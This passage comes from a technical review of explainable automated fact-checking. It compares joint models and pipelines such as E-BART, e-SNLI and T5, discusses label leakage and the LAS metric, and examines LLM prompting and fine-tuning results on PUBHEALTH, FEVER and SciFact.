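More recent studies prompt large language models instead of training joint ones, so they don't repeat the comparison between ARSJoint and a pipeline, but they show that retrieval errors still propagate. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, gave two Llama 3.1 models either retrieved or correct evidence for SciFact claims. The correct evidence raised accuracy by 18 points for the larger model and 19 for the smaller one. Retrieved evidence added only 0.3 points to the accuracy each model had from the claim alone.

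Finding the right sentences is easier once the system has the right document. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026) tested this step in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*. For 94% of 166 SciFact claims, a simple search put at least one evidence sentence among the top five. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, then reached a macro F1 of 0.79 using five retrieved sentences per claim, without training on the task. This score covers both SciFact and clinical trial claims, and the study did not test whole documents for comparison.

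Elbakian and Carton (2025) measured the value of context more directly in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*. They gave 300 SciFact claims, each with an abstract, to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| What the model receives or does | GPT-4 accuracy | Gemini accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract, verdict only | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Abstract, verdict then evidence | 87.0% | 83.7% |
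| Abstract, evidence then verdict | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| Abstract and human-marked evidence | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Human-marked evidence only | 90.7% | 89.0% |

Removing the rest of the abstract lowered the two models' scores by 4.0 and 5.7 points, even though human annotators had chosen the evidence that remained. Both models still did better with that evidence alone than with the whole abstract and no evidence marked. Some of this advantage may be artificial, because a "no info" claim has no marked evidence, and its absence could reveal the answer. The order of verdict and evidence made a significant difference only for GPT-4, which did better with the verdict first.

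Wrong verdicts usually came with poor evidence. When GPT-4 selected evidence first, its evidence F1 was 0.76 for correct verdicts and 0.11 for wrong ones. Recall was about the same in both cases, but precision fell from 0.84 to 0.12, probably because many of the errors were on claims with no evidence in the abstract, and GPT-4 quoted something anyway. A system that selects evidence first therefore needs to reliably recognize when an abstract contains no evidence and return none.

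The benefit of using the full text may also depend on the model. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested language models on 84 false scientific claims from outside SciFact, giving them either selected passages or the full study. GPT-5 rejected 74.6% of the claims with the full study and 69.1% with the passages, while Qwen3-32B rejected 73.4% with the full study and 77.0% with the passages. These gaps are only about three to five claims, and because every claim was false, a model could also score higher simply by rejecting more claims.

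## Models that write free-text explanations: E-BART and the sentence-inference experiments

The fact-checking model E-BART writes its own explanations, whereas ExPred and the SciFact systems copy theirs from the evidence. Writing explanations lowered E-BART's accuracy by less than one point. Most of the other evidence on free-text explanations comes from sentence inference, a task in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

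### Explaining before or after the label on e-SNLI

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Deciding which of these applies resembles fact-checking, with the premise as evidence and the second sentence as the claim. In one pair labelled "contradiction", the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the second sentence describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

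Crowd workers first highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote an explanation that would make sense without the sentence pair. The researchers graded 1,000 of these explanations and found an error rate of about 10% overall and about 20% for entailment.

Camburu and colleagues built a model for each order using LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text. In the predict-then-explain model, a classifier predicts the label, and a decoder then writes an explanation with that label as its first word. The two parts train jointly. In the explain-then-predict model, one network writes an explanation from the sentence pair, and a separately trained network predicts the label from the explanation alone. This is stricter than a strict pipeline in fact-checking, where the label predictor still receives the claim.

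| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 84.0% | None |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Explaining first gave better explanations but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The drop is probably real, because the standard deviation over five seeds was below 0.5 points for every model. The second network reached 96.8% accuracy when given human explanations, so most of its errors, and therefore the drop, must come from the poor explanations that the first network wrote.

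Some of the 15-point gap in explanation quality may reflect how the group chose each model's settings rather than the order of prediction and explanation. The group chose the settings of the predict-then-explain model by label accuracy, and those of the other models by how well they predicted the words of human explanations. Attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual words of the sentence pair, added another 14 points, but the group did not try it in the predict-then-explain model.

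The researchers graded only the first 100 test pairs themselves. For the predict-then-explain model, they counted only the 80 pairs it labelled correctly. They do not report whether they did the same for the other two models.

They also found that BLEU, a word-overlap score, was useless for judging these explanations. The predict-then-explain model scored 22.4, and one human explanation compared with two others scored 22.5, but only about a third of the model's explanations were correct.

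Camburu and colleagues argue that a correct label from the explain-first model is more likely to rest on the right reasons. They have some support for this, because shortcuts that work for labels mostly fail for explanations. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right from patterns in the wording, but a similar network wrote only about seven correct explanations.

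The explanations did not carry over well to new text, though. Without further training, the predict-then-explain model labelled 57% of pairs correctly on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied genres. Only 1.9% of the explanations for its correct labels were correct, and most were nonsense or off-topic. This is worrying because a fact-checker constantly meets new topics, although the model is very old by current standards.

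### How E-BART works

In *E-BART*, Brand, Roitero and colleagues trained one model to write an explanation and predict a verdict for FEVER claims. They started from BART, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes text one token at a time. They added a "joint prediction head" on top of the decoder, with one output for the next token of the explanation and another for the verdict. Training minimises a weighted sum of the explanation loss and the verdict loss.

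The encoder reads the claim and the evidence, and the decoder then writes the explanation. The decoder runs over the complete explanation again, and the head computes the verdict from the decoder's state at the end of the text.

That last state depends on the whole explanation and on the encoder's representation of the claim and evidence. So E-BART is a joint model that explains first, but it is not a strict pipeline, because information from the claim and evidence can influence the verdict without passing through the explanation.

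During training, the decoder receives the explanation from the dataset instead of its own, so the verdict output learns from explanations that may be better than the ones it will get after training. ExPred avoids this mismatch by training its second stage on the first stage's selections.

The explanations come from e-FEVER, which Dominik Stammbach and Elliott Ash released in 2020. It covers 50,000 of FEVER's training claims and 17,687 of its development claims. GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, wrote each explanation by summarising the retrieved evidence relevant to the claim. When it classed the evidence as insufficient, it returned a fixed "null" explanation. Brand and colleagues trained one version of E-BART on the 40,702 training claims with non-null explanations and another on all 50,000.

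E-BART therefore learns to imitate GPT-3, and its ROUGE scores measure how well it does so. Its ROUGE-1 score of 73.6 is about twice that of the 2020 PolitiFact models, but the reference texts for those models were journalists' summaries of long articles, so comparing the scores doesn't show which system explains better.

The two versions were 75.0% and 75.1% accurate on FEVER's development claims. DOMLIN, an earlier system built from BERT models, reached 72.1% with the same retrieved evidence. Brand and colleagues say this comparison isolates E-BART's contribution. It rules out better retrieval as the cause of the three-point gain, but E-BART also has a stronger base model, so the gain could come from BART, from the explanations or from both.

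### E-BART against two separate models

A second experiment distinguishes between these possibilities. Brand and colleagues trained one BART model only to predict verdicts and another only to write explanations. They compared this pair, called Separate-BART, with E-BART on the e-FEVER development claims that have a real explanation.

| Measure | E-BART | Separate-BART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict accuracy, all three labels | 78.2% | 78.9% |
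| Verdict accuracy without "not enough info" | 87.2% | 88.1% |
| ROUGE-1 | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| ROUGE-2 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| Judge agrees with verdict, all three labels | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Judge agrees, without "not enough info" | 91.8% | 90.4% |

The separate verdict model was slightly more accurate, even though the group cut its inputs to 256 tokens to save memory, which shortened 4.56% of them. E-BART's lead over DOMLIN probably comes from BART, since a BART model that generates no explanations does at least as well.

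The comparison is imperfect because the separate verdict model was trained with an effective batch size of 32 and E-BART with a batch size of four, and the paper reports a single score for each. The scores are consistent with either a small accuracy loss from joint training or no effect. They do not support the idea that learning to explain makes a model better at verdicts, which Atanasova's group had suggested after their one-point gain on PolitiFact.

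The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether each system's explanations fit its verdicts. The group trained a third BART model, the judge, to predict the verdict from a claim and its e-FEVER explanation, without seeing the evidence. They then gave the judge the explanations from E-BART and Separate-BART and counted how often its verdict matched the system's.

E-BART did better, reducing conflicts from 14.2% of claims to 13.2%. Two unconnected models already agree most of the time because both are usually right. Some of the remaining conflicts must also be the judge's mistakes, and the paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy on e-FEVER's original explanations.

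E-BART's explanation can still contradict its verdict. One claim was that CBS is the network that aired the sitcom *The Millers*, and according to the evidence, the show ran on CBS. E-BART correctly predicted "supports". Its explanation was that the show aired on CBS but that "it does not say whether it was the network that aired it". A reader who believed this explanation would have chosen "not enough info". The verdict output had access to the evidence through the encoder and apparently used it.

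Brand and colleagues argue that explanations from a joint model "more closely reflect" its decisions, though they call the judge test inconclusive. E-BART's design would allow a more direct test, which is to replace the finished explanation with one for a different claim before the decoder's final pass and measure how often the verdict changes. If the verdict rarely changed, the explanation would have little influence on it, even if the two usually agreed.

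### What readers gained from E-BART's explanations

The researchers also asked crowd workers to judge 52 FEVER claims, half of them true. Ten people judged each claim without help, and ten others judged it with E-BART's explanation. Neither group saw the evidence.

| Judgements | Claim only | Claim and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims judged false | 138 of 260 | 167 of 260 |
| True claims judged true | 226 of 260 | 213 of 260 |
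| All correct judgements | 364 of 520 | 380 of 520 |

The explanations helped people catch false claims but also led them to reject more true ones. Brand and colleagues accurately describe this as making people more sceptical. The net gain was 16 correct judgements out of 520. By majority vote among the ten people, the number of claims judged correctly rose from 43 to 47.

The paper reports that both improvements are statistically significant under a Mann-Whitney test. But a standard two-proportion test on the 520 judgements indicates that chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The improvement on false claims is more convincing, because chance would produce one that large only about 1% of the time.

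*A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Roitero, Soprano and Demartini, 2022), a later journal version, reports a larger human evaluation in which E-BART's explanations were competitive with the ground-truth ones. The 52-claim study tests whether explanations help people who have no evidence in front of them. It has no group that saw Separate-BART's explanations, so joint training may have nothing to do with the result.

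### How an explanation can leak the label

An explanation can easily agree with a verdict if it simply reveals what the verdict is. Two of the E-BART explanations that the paper prints as examples for SNLI pairs do little more than that. One has the form "[first sentence] is a rephrasing of [second sentence]", and the other has the form "Just because [first sentence] does not mean that [second sentence]". Camburu and colleagues had listed such templates as uninformative and had workers rewrite the explanations they detected that used them. A judge could infer the label from the template alone, without learning why the label is right.

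Hase and colleagues call this label leakage. They start from simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output, and ask how much the explanation improves the prediction. The observer in most of their tests is another language model, T5. An explanation could seem useful when the observer can already predict the output from the input, or when the explanation restates the output. Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), corrects for both:

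$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1)$$

Here x is the input, ŷ is the model's output and ê is its explanation. Each 𝟙 is 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from what is to the right of the bar, and 0 otherwise. The value k is 1 if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, which means the explanation leaks. The number of explanations with a given value of k is n_k.

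Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 20 points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The plain average is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 points. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points.

An explanation can leak and still be good, as in "The Bay Area has many towns, so the claim is false." By this measure, about 97% of human explanations leak on SNLI and 85% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Leakage becomes a problem when an explanation's score on a test depends only on the leak.

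In the E-BART test, a judge predicts the verdict from the claim and the explanation, which is nearly the same prediction that Hase and colleagues use to detect leakage. To find out whether the explanations do more than leak the verdict, the test would also need to compare a judge's predictions from the claim and evidence with and without the explanation.

Hase and colleagues compared four designs built on T5, all trained on human explanations. In the first two, a single model predicts labels and writes explanations. In the other two, one model writes explanations and a second predicts the label from the input and the explanation.

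| Design | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, SNLI | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | None | None | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Shared model, explains without the label | −15.8 | −7.1 | 88.4% | 69.3% |
| Shared model, explains its label | 4.3 | −1.3 | 88.0% | 69.0% |
| Explains first, then predicts | 0.6 | 3.8 | 87.7% | 66.7% |
| Explains every label, then chooses | 6.7 | 10.3 | 87.7% | 68.8% |
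| Human explanations | 4.3 | 14.7 | None | None |

Explanations written for a particular label helped the observer more than those written without one. None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant, so the researchers found no trade-off between explaining and accuracy. The explain-first model is not a strict pipeline, which may be why it avoided most of the accuracy loss that Camburu and colleagues had measured.

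LAS can be unstable, and it depends on the observer. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score. The first shared model scored −15.8, −5.6 and −4.7 on SNLI with three different seeds. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa as the observer, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.3 to −1.1. The three researchers who acted as observers on 600 examples agreed only moderately with T5 on the effect of each explanation (rank correlation 0.29).

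A high LAS would not establish faithfulness either. A separate model that writes a sensible argument for whatever verdict it is given could help an observer predict the verdicts, even though its arguments played no part in producing them. The designs that explain a known label did well in this experiment for a reason largely unrelated to how the model chose the label.

People seem to reward leakage too. When crowd workers rated explanations for Hase and colleagues, the best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could guess the label from the explanation alone, and ratings did not follow LAS. A fact-checking study that asks readers which explanation they prefer may therefore favour the one that states the verdict most plainly.

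### Joint models and pipelines built on T5

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a joint T5 model with a pipeline of two T5 models, which has twice as many parameters. The joint model writes the label and then the explanation as one piece of text. In the pipeline, the first model writes an explanation, and the second uses it to choose a label without seeing the question or the sentence pair. For CommonsenseQA, the second model also sees the possible answers.

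The human explanations for CommonsenseQA come from a dataset called CoS-E. Its first version has three possible answers per question and its second has five.

| Label accuracy | Label only | Joint model | Strict pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.2% | 64.8% | 53.5% |
| CoS-E, second version | 61.8% | 55.6% | 45.5% |

On e-SNLI the pipeline was 1.7 points behind the joint model, a slightly smaller gap than with LSTMs. On the CoS-E questions it was at least ten points behind. Training set size may be part of the reason, since e-SNLI has about 549,000 training examples and the two versions of CoS-E have fewer than 10,000 each. CoS-E explanations also depend more on the question, because nobody asked the annotators to make them self-contained.

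One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the possible answers are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The second model has to choose among the three answers without access to the question.

To find where the pipeline went wrong, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave explanations from different sources to two label models, one of which also saw the question. They had trained both on human explanations. The table shows accuracy on the first version of CoS-E. (The two lower figures in the last column follow from differences that the paper reports.)

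| Source of explanation | Label model sees answers and explanation | Label model also sees the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Joint model | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| Pipeline's first model | 53.5% | 57.1% |

Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that hiding the question lowers performance, since even human explanations scored 5.6 points lower without it. They also conclude that the joint model's explanations point more clearly to the correct answer because its training included labels.

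Leakage may weaken the second conclusion, because the joint model chooses its answer before explaining it and can repeat that answer in the explanation. For the hamburger question, it explained "have fun" by writing that having fun is the only thing people are trying to do. A label model could easily recover the answer from this sentence, even though the sentence gives no reason for it. The joint model's own accuracy was 64.8%, so a score of 62.0% may mean little more than that the label model can usually find the answer in the explanation.

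The last column also shows that adding an explanation from the pipeline made the result worse, which the paper does not discuss much. The label model reached 57.1% with the question and the explanation, while a T5 model that saw only the question reached 69.2%. Missing information cannot be the cause, because both models saw the question.

The most likely cause is the training data. The label model learned to rely on explanations because it trained on human ones, most of which reveal the correct answer. At test time it received explanations that were often wrong. Hase and colleagues' explain-first model also takes the question and a generated explanation as input, but its label model trained on generated explanations. It scored 66.7% on the same validation questions with the same size of T5. The experiments differ in other ways (Hase and colleagues picked the best of five runs, for example),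 but a gap of almost ten points suggests that the label model's training data matters more than whether it receives the question.

The two papers also got different results from their joint models. Wiegreffe and colleagues' model scored 4.3 points lower than the label-only model, while Hase and colleagues' shared models scored no lower. This is possibly because Wiegreffe and colleagues' model writes the label and explanation as a single text, so the label is a small part of what it learns to predict, while Hase and colleagues' models treat them as two tasks with equal weights. Random variation could also account for some of the difference, since there are only 950 validation questions.

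### Testing whether label and explanation are connected

Wiegreffe and colleagues then devised two tests of whether the joint model's labels and explanations come from related processes. They point out that a large model could learn to predict labels and to imitate human explanations without using much shared information.

One test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label and explanation depend on each other, or on the same information, they should break down at about the same noise level. They did, and for the first version of CoS-E, both were fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15 and collapsed by 20.

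This is weak evidence, because at a variance of 20 the model can barely write, and two unrelated skills might well both fail under damage this severe. At that variance, its output for the hamburger question includes "a hamburger is a hamburger". The researchers also counted a label as wrong whenever the model failed to write the word that separates the label from the explanation.

The other test measures whether the same input words matter for both outputs. The researchers used gradients to find the words that most influenced the explanation, masked those words, up to 30% of the input, and retrained the model. Label accuracy fell further than when they masked random words. Masking the words that mattered for the label likewise made the explanations worse. This is better evidence of a connection, but a word like "hamburger" would probably matter for almost any task involving that question.

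Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so a model can pass both tests and still give an explanation that isn't the real reason for its label.

### When explanations help a model learn

The accuracy results above show no clear gain from training on explanations, which is odd if explanations contain useful information. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, investigated when explanations help. They note that several earlier studies, including e-SNLI and the T5 comparisons, trained models to write explanations as an extra task, and that none improved accuracy on the main task.

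They built an artificial task in which explanations were certain to be useful. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two particular numbers occurs more often, for example whether there are more 80s than 40s. The first number in the list, the index, determines which numbers to compare, but the model isn't given the rule. An explanation states the numbers to compare for a given index. When the model classifies a new list, it can retrieve explanations written for earlier lists.

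With 500 different rules and 5,000 training examples, a model without explanations reached about 62% accuracy. Adding retrieved explanations raised this to more than 98%, while using ten times as much training data without explanations raised it to only 87%. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy far more than additional labels.

The same method made no significant difference to accuracy on real data. On e-SNLI, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.4% with the full training set, and on two datasets about relations between people, places and things it changed by 0.3 points or less. On one of those datasets, increasing the training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples helped more than explanations did.

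Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of six conditions does not hold for these datasets. Explanations must give the model information it cannot infer as easily from the input, and the model must be able to interpret them. They must also be relevant to other examples, and some easily computed feature must link them to those examples. When the researchers removed the index from the artificial task, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. The classifier and the retrieval model must also each be reasonably good before they are trained together, since training both from the start failed.

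FEVER explanations probably fall short on relevance. For the claim that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, GPT-3's explanation in e-FEVER is that she was capable of writing, which doesn't help with claims about anyone else. An explanation that stated a general principle, for example that a cancelled loan modification is not necessarily a default, might help with later claims.

The artificial task gives little evidence that explanations stop a model from relying on shortcuts. Hase and Bansal made a misleading feature match the real one throughout the training data, and gave the model explanations that named only the real one. On test data where the two features no longer always matched, accuracy was about 75%, which is what a model would get by using both features indiscriminately.

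In a shorter version of the paper, Hase and Bansal (2022) list the exceptions they know of in language tasks. Free-text explanations had improved accuracy when a model received the same set for every input, when it retrieved them from the training data, and when a 280-billion-parameter model received them in its prompt. In all three cases the explanations were part of the input, whereas E-BART and the joint T5 models must learn to write them.

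### What carries over to fact-checking

The finding best supported by fact-checking experiments is that joint training lowers accuracy only slightly. E-BART lost less than a point on FEVER, and the T5 model lost 0.1 points on e-SNLI. Both were trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, but real fact-checks are much scarcer. PUBHEALTH and the PolitiFact data each have about as many claims as CoS-E has questions, and on CoS-E the joint model lost four to six points. The loss may therefore be larger on smaller fact-checking datasets than it was on FEVER, at least for models that need this kind of training.

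Strict pipelines with free-text explanations are harder to assess. For FEVER, Wiegreffe and colleagues' table of earlier pipelines lists only ones with copied rationales. A fact-checking pipeline would have one advantage over a sentence-inference pipeline, because its verdict model would still receive the claim it is judging. But it would also have to condense more text. A sentence pair in SNLI averages only 20 tokens and its explanation 12, so the explanation can include nearly everything that matters. A PolitiFact summary is about a tenth as long as the article it condenses, so it could much more easily omit something important.

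Training a verdict model on human explanations and then giving it generated ones should affect fact-checking in the same way, because the problem is not specific to everyday questions. The effect may even be worse in fact-checking, because a journalist's explanation usually makes the verdict obvious. A model trained on such explanations would learn to rely on them, and would then rely on a generated explanation even when it is wrong.

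Leakage is also a concern in fact-checking, but Hase and colleagues tested their correction for it only on SNLI and CommonsenseQA. Applying the correction to fact-checks would require an observer that can handle long evidence, and enough non-leaking explanations to give a stable score. It would also not detect explanations that support the verdict but attribute a fact to a source that does not contain it, a problem that rarely arises with sentence pairs. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) addresses this problem with a protocol called citation masking and recovery.

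## Asking large language models for a verdict, an explanation or both: public health claims

E-BART and the T5 models had to learn to explain from thousands of written examples. Large language models can explain on request, so researchers can compare designs by changing the prompt. *Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues, 2024) asked seven models for a verdict, an explanation or both on PUBHEALTH. Asking for both usually raised macro F1. But the large gains were in weak models that had been less accurate than always answering "true", and those gains mostly disappeared once the prompt included worked examples. After fine-tuning, the difference was less than two points in either direction.

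### Three tasks on the same claims

The models were GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Falcon-180B, Llama 2 70B, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B. All are from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are outdated.

PUBHEALTH articles average about 700 words, which is too long for several of these models when the prompt also contains examples. The group therefore used GPT-3.5 to condense most articles to about 350 words. Every model received a claim and one of these summaries.

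In the verdict task, the model classified the claim as true, false, mixture or unproven. In the explanation task, it received the correct verdict and explained why it fit the claim. In the combined task, it chose a verdict and explained its reasoning without being given the correct verdict.

The combined prompt specified a verdict field followed by an explanation field. As in any verdict-first output, the request for an explanation can affect the verdict because it is part of the prompt, but the explanation itself can't because it comes after the verdict.

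Some of the summaries also reveal the verdict. One claim was that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert program, which publicises child abductions, because of a government shutdown. The summary states at both the start and the end that the claim is false. Zarharan and colleagues had tried telling GPT-3.5 not to judge the claims, but saw little difference and left the instruction out. Revealing the verdict affects the verdict and combined tasks equally, but it leaves less for an explanation to contribute.

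### Verdict scores with and without an explanation

The table shows macro F1 scores (out of 100) on the 1,232 test claims. Few-shot prompts contained one to nine worked examples. The group fine-tuned only the two smallest models.

| Setting | Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Zero-shot | GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 51.4 | 53.9 |
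| Zero-shot | GPT-4 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Zero-shot | Falcon-180B | 36.6 | 44.2 |
| Zero-shot | Llama 2 70B | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| Zero-shot | Vicuna-13B | 23.2 | 47.4 |
| Zero-shot | Mistral-7B | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| Few-shot | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 49.9 | 56.6 |
| Few-shot | GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 52.9 | 54.5 |
| Few-shot | GPT-4 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Few-shot | Falcon-180B | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| Few-shot | Llama 2 70B | 49.3 | 49.0 |
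| Few-shot | Vicuna-13B | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| Few-shot | Mistral-7B | 44.9 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuned | Vicuna-13B | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Fine-tuned | Mistral-7B | 72.0 | 70.1 |

The combined task has the higher score in 11 of the 16 rows. The best score, 72.0, comes from a model that gives only a verdict. That score is slightly higher than the 70.5 that PUBHEALTH's creators reported for their original system in 2020.

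The few-shot rows don't isolate the effect of asking for an explanation, because the group chose the number of examples separately for each task. Falcon-180B was given two examples in the verdict task and one in the combined task, which might account for part of its 6.7-point drop. GPT-4 was given two in the verdict task and nine in the combined task. The group also chose the number for the combined task partly on the quality of the explanations, so it was not always the number that gave the best verdicts.

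The fine-tuned models differ between tasks in number of training epochs and dropout rate, and each score comes from a single run. A few predictions can also change macro F1 noticeably, because only 45 claims in the test set are "unproven". By a rough calculation, classifying five more of those correctly would raise macro F1 by about two points, as much as the difference between the two versions of Mistral.

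### Why the weakest models gained most

Vicuna gained 24 points and Mistral 21 in the zero-shot setting. In the verdict task, Vicuna was right on only 29.5% of claims and Mistral on 25.7%, while answering "true" every time would have been right on 48.6%.

One likely reason is the limit on answer length. The open models could generate only five tokens in the verdict task, compared with 360 in the combined task. Although the models were told to answer with a single word, one that began with "Based on the context, the claim" would run out of tokens before reaching a label. In the combined task, the limit left room for a label even after a wordy opening.

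The other settings support this. Vicuna's gain from the combined task shrank from 24.2 points to 2.4 with worked examples, which show the model what an answer should look like, and to 1.5 with fine-tuning, which teaches the format more thoroughly. Mistral's gain fell from 21.0 points to 6.7 with worked examples and became a loss of 1.9 with fine-tuning. If explaining had helped these models judge claims, the benefit would probably not have faded as they learned the format.

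Cut-off answers can't be the full explanation, though, because they should lower recall by about the same proportion for every label. In the verdict task, Vicuna's average recall over the four labels was 34.6%, higher than its accuracy of 29.5%, so it did worse on the common labels than on the rare ones. In the combined task it did better on the common labels, with an average recall of 49.6% and an accuracy of 58.0%. Vicuna may also have chosen a rare label too often when it had to answer in one word, or the scoring may have counted unclear answers as a rare label. The paper doesn't report how many answers lacked a valid label.

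Mistral's precision figures are another sign that malformed answers affected the results. In the few-shot combined task, its precision averages 51.9% over the four labels. Given the test set's mix of labels, weighting this average by how common each label is could raise it to at most 81.3%, but the paper reports a weighted average of 89.5%. The group may have scored only the answers from which it could extract a label, or one of the figures may be a misprint. If the group left answers out, Mistral's two few-shot scores don't cover the same claims.

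GPT-4 probably had no trouble with the format, and its zero-shot scores were 53.2 and 53.4. This comparison is the experiment's best estimate of how asking for an explanation after the verdict affects a capable model's verdicts, and the effect is close to zero.

### What the annotators saw in the explanations

Few studies have people judge the explanations, according to *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025). Zarharan and colleagues had five annotators spend about 250 hours judging explanations from ten combinations of model, setting and task, with 52 claims for each. The seven criteria included whether an explanation repeated the claim, whether it left out something important, and which verdict a reader would infer from it.

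The group concluded that explanations from the combined task tend to be better than those from the explanation-only task. The annotators saw only the best model in each category, so only two models can be compared directly across both tasks in the same setting.

| Result for 52 claims | GPT-4 zero-shot, explanation only | GPT-4 zero-shot, combined | Vicuna fine-tuned, explanation only | Vicuna fine-tuned, combined |
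| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator infers the true verdict | 47 | 35 | 36 | 39 |
| Explanation repeats the claim | 44% | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| Explanation repeats itself | 17% | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Explanation adds outside information | 4% | 4% | 25% | 37% |
| Meets all seven criteria | 37% | 38% | 25% | 40% |

The combined task reduced repetition. Zarharan and colleagues suggest that a model given the verdict just summarises the context, whereas one that has to predict it looks for the relevant facts. Length may be a simpler reason. Explanations averaged 94 words in the combined task and 123 in the explanation task, and a shorter text has less room for repetition.

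In the group's statistical tests, neither model's improvement on all seven criteria was significant (p = 1.00 for GPT-4 and 0.12 for Vicuna). On a looser score that ignores repetition and consistency, GPT-4 did significantly better in the explanation task, at 77% against 60%.

That advantage probably arises because the explanation task gives the model the true verdict. In the combined task, annotators inferred the true verdict from 35 of GPT-4's 52 explanations, or 67%, which is also GPT-4's verdict accuracy on the whole test set. When GPT-4 chose the wrong verdict, its explanation presumably supported that verdict. A real fact-checking system isn't given the true verdict either, so scores from the explanation task overstate how often its explanations would lead a reader to the true verdict.

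Giving a model the verdict doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Given a verdict of false for the Amber Alert claim, fine-tuned Vicuna repeated the claim word for word. When asked for both a verdict and an explanation, it correctly wrote that only a federal website had gone down, but also mentioned a "Share Your Renewal Act" that isn't in the summary.

Fine-tuned Vicuna's poor explanations may result from its training data, PUBHEALTH. Annotators found that only 19% of the dataset's explanations met all seven criteria, and half contained information that was not in the article. For a claim that a supplement called InteliGEN boosts brain function, the dataset's explanation is about holidaymakers fleeing bushfires in Australia. The two fine-tuned versions of Vicuna produced explanations of the same claim about an earthquake in Indonesia and a measles outbreak in South Africa.

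Fine-tuned models nevertheless had the highest ROUGE scores because they had learned to imitate these texts. Their ROUGE-1 was 34 to 36, compared with 25 to 26 for zero-shot GPT-4. No automatic score had a correlation above 0.24 with any human rating.

### Learning the verdicts before the explanations

Fine-tuning Vicuna and Mistral on verdicts and explanations together did little harm to their verdicts, but the harm can be severe with a smaller model. In *Take It Easy*, Yang and Rocha (2024) fine-tuned T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write a verdict followed by an explanation. It scored 15 points lower on PUBHEALTH and 22 points lower on AVeriTeC than the same model trained only on verdicts.

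Yang and Rocha's remedy, label-adaptive self-rationalization, trains the model in two steps. The model first learns to predict verdicts from a claim and its evidence. Training then continues on the same claims, with the explanation added after the verdict. T5's earlier training had included sentence-inference data, so Yang and Rocha used the label names from that data for three of the verdicts: "entailment" for supported, "contradiction" for refuted and "neutral" for not enough evidence. The fourth label, "mixture", was new to the model.

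| Training of T5-3B | AVeriTeC, macro F1 | PUBHEALTH, macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.5 | 27.7 |
| Verdict and explanation from the start | 44.2 | 59.2 |
| Verdict only | 66.3 | 74.1 |
| Verdict only, then verdict and explanation | 69.4 | 72.3 |

The two-step model beats direct joint training by 25 points on AVeriTeC and 13 on PUBHEALTH, the gains that the paper emphasises. The comparison with verdict-only training matters more for judging how explanations affect accuracy. The two-step model scores 3.1 points higher than verdict-only training on one dataset and 1.8 lower on the other, so it mostly recovers accuracy that was lost in joint training.

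The explanations may not account for even the 3.1 points. Each round of fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs, so the two-step model trained twice as long as the others. Yang and Rocha did not train a verdict-only model for a second round or a direct joint model for 100 epochs. Either would have helped to separate the effect of training order from that of training length.

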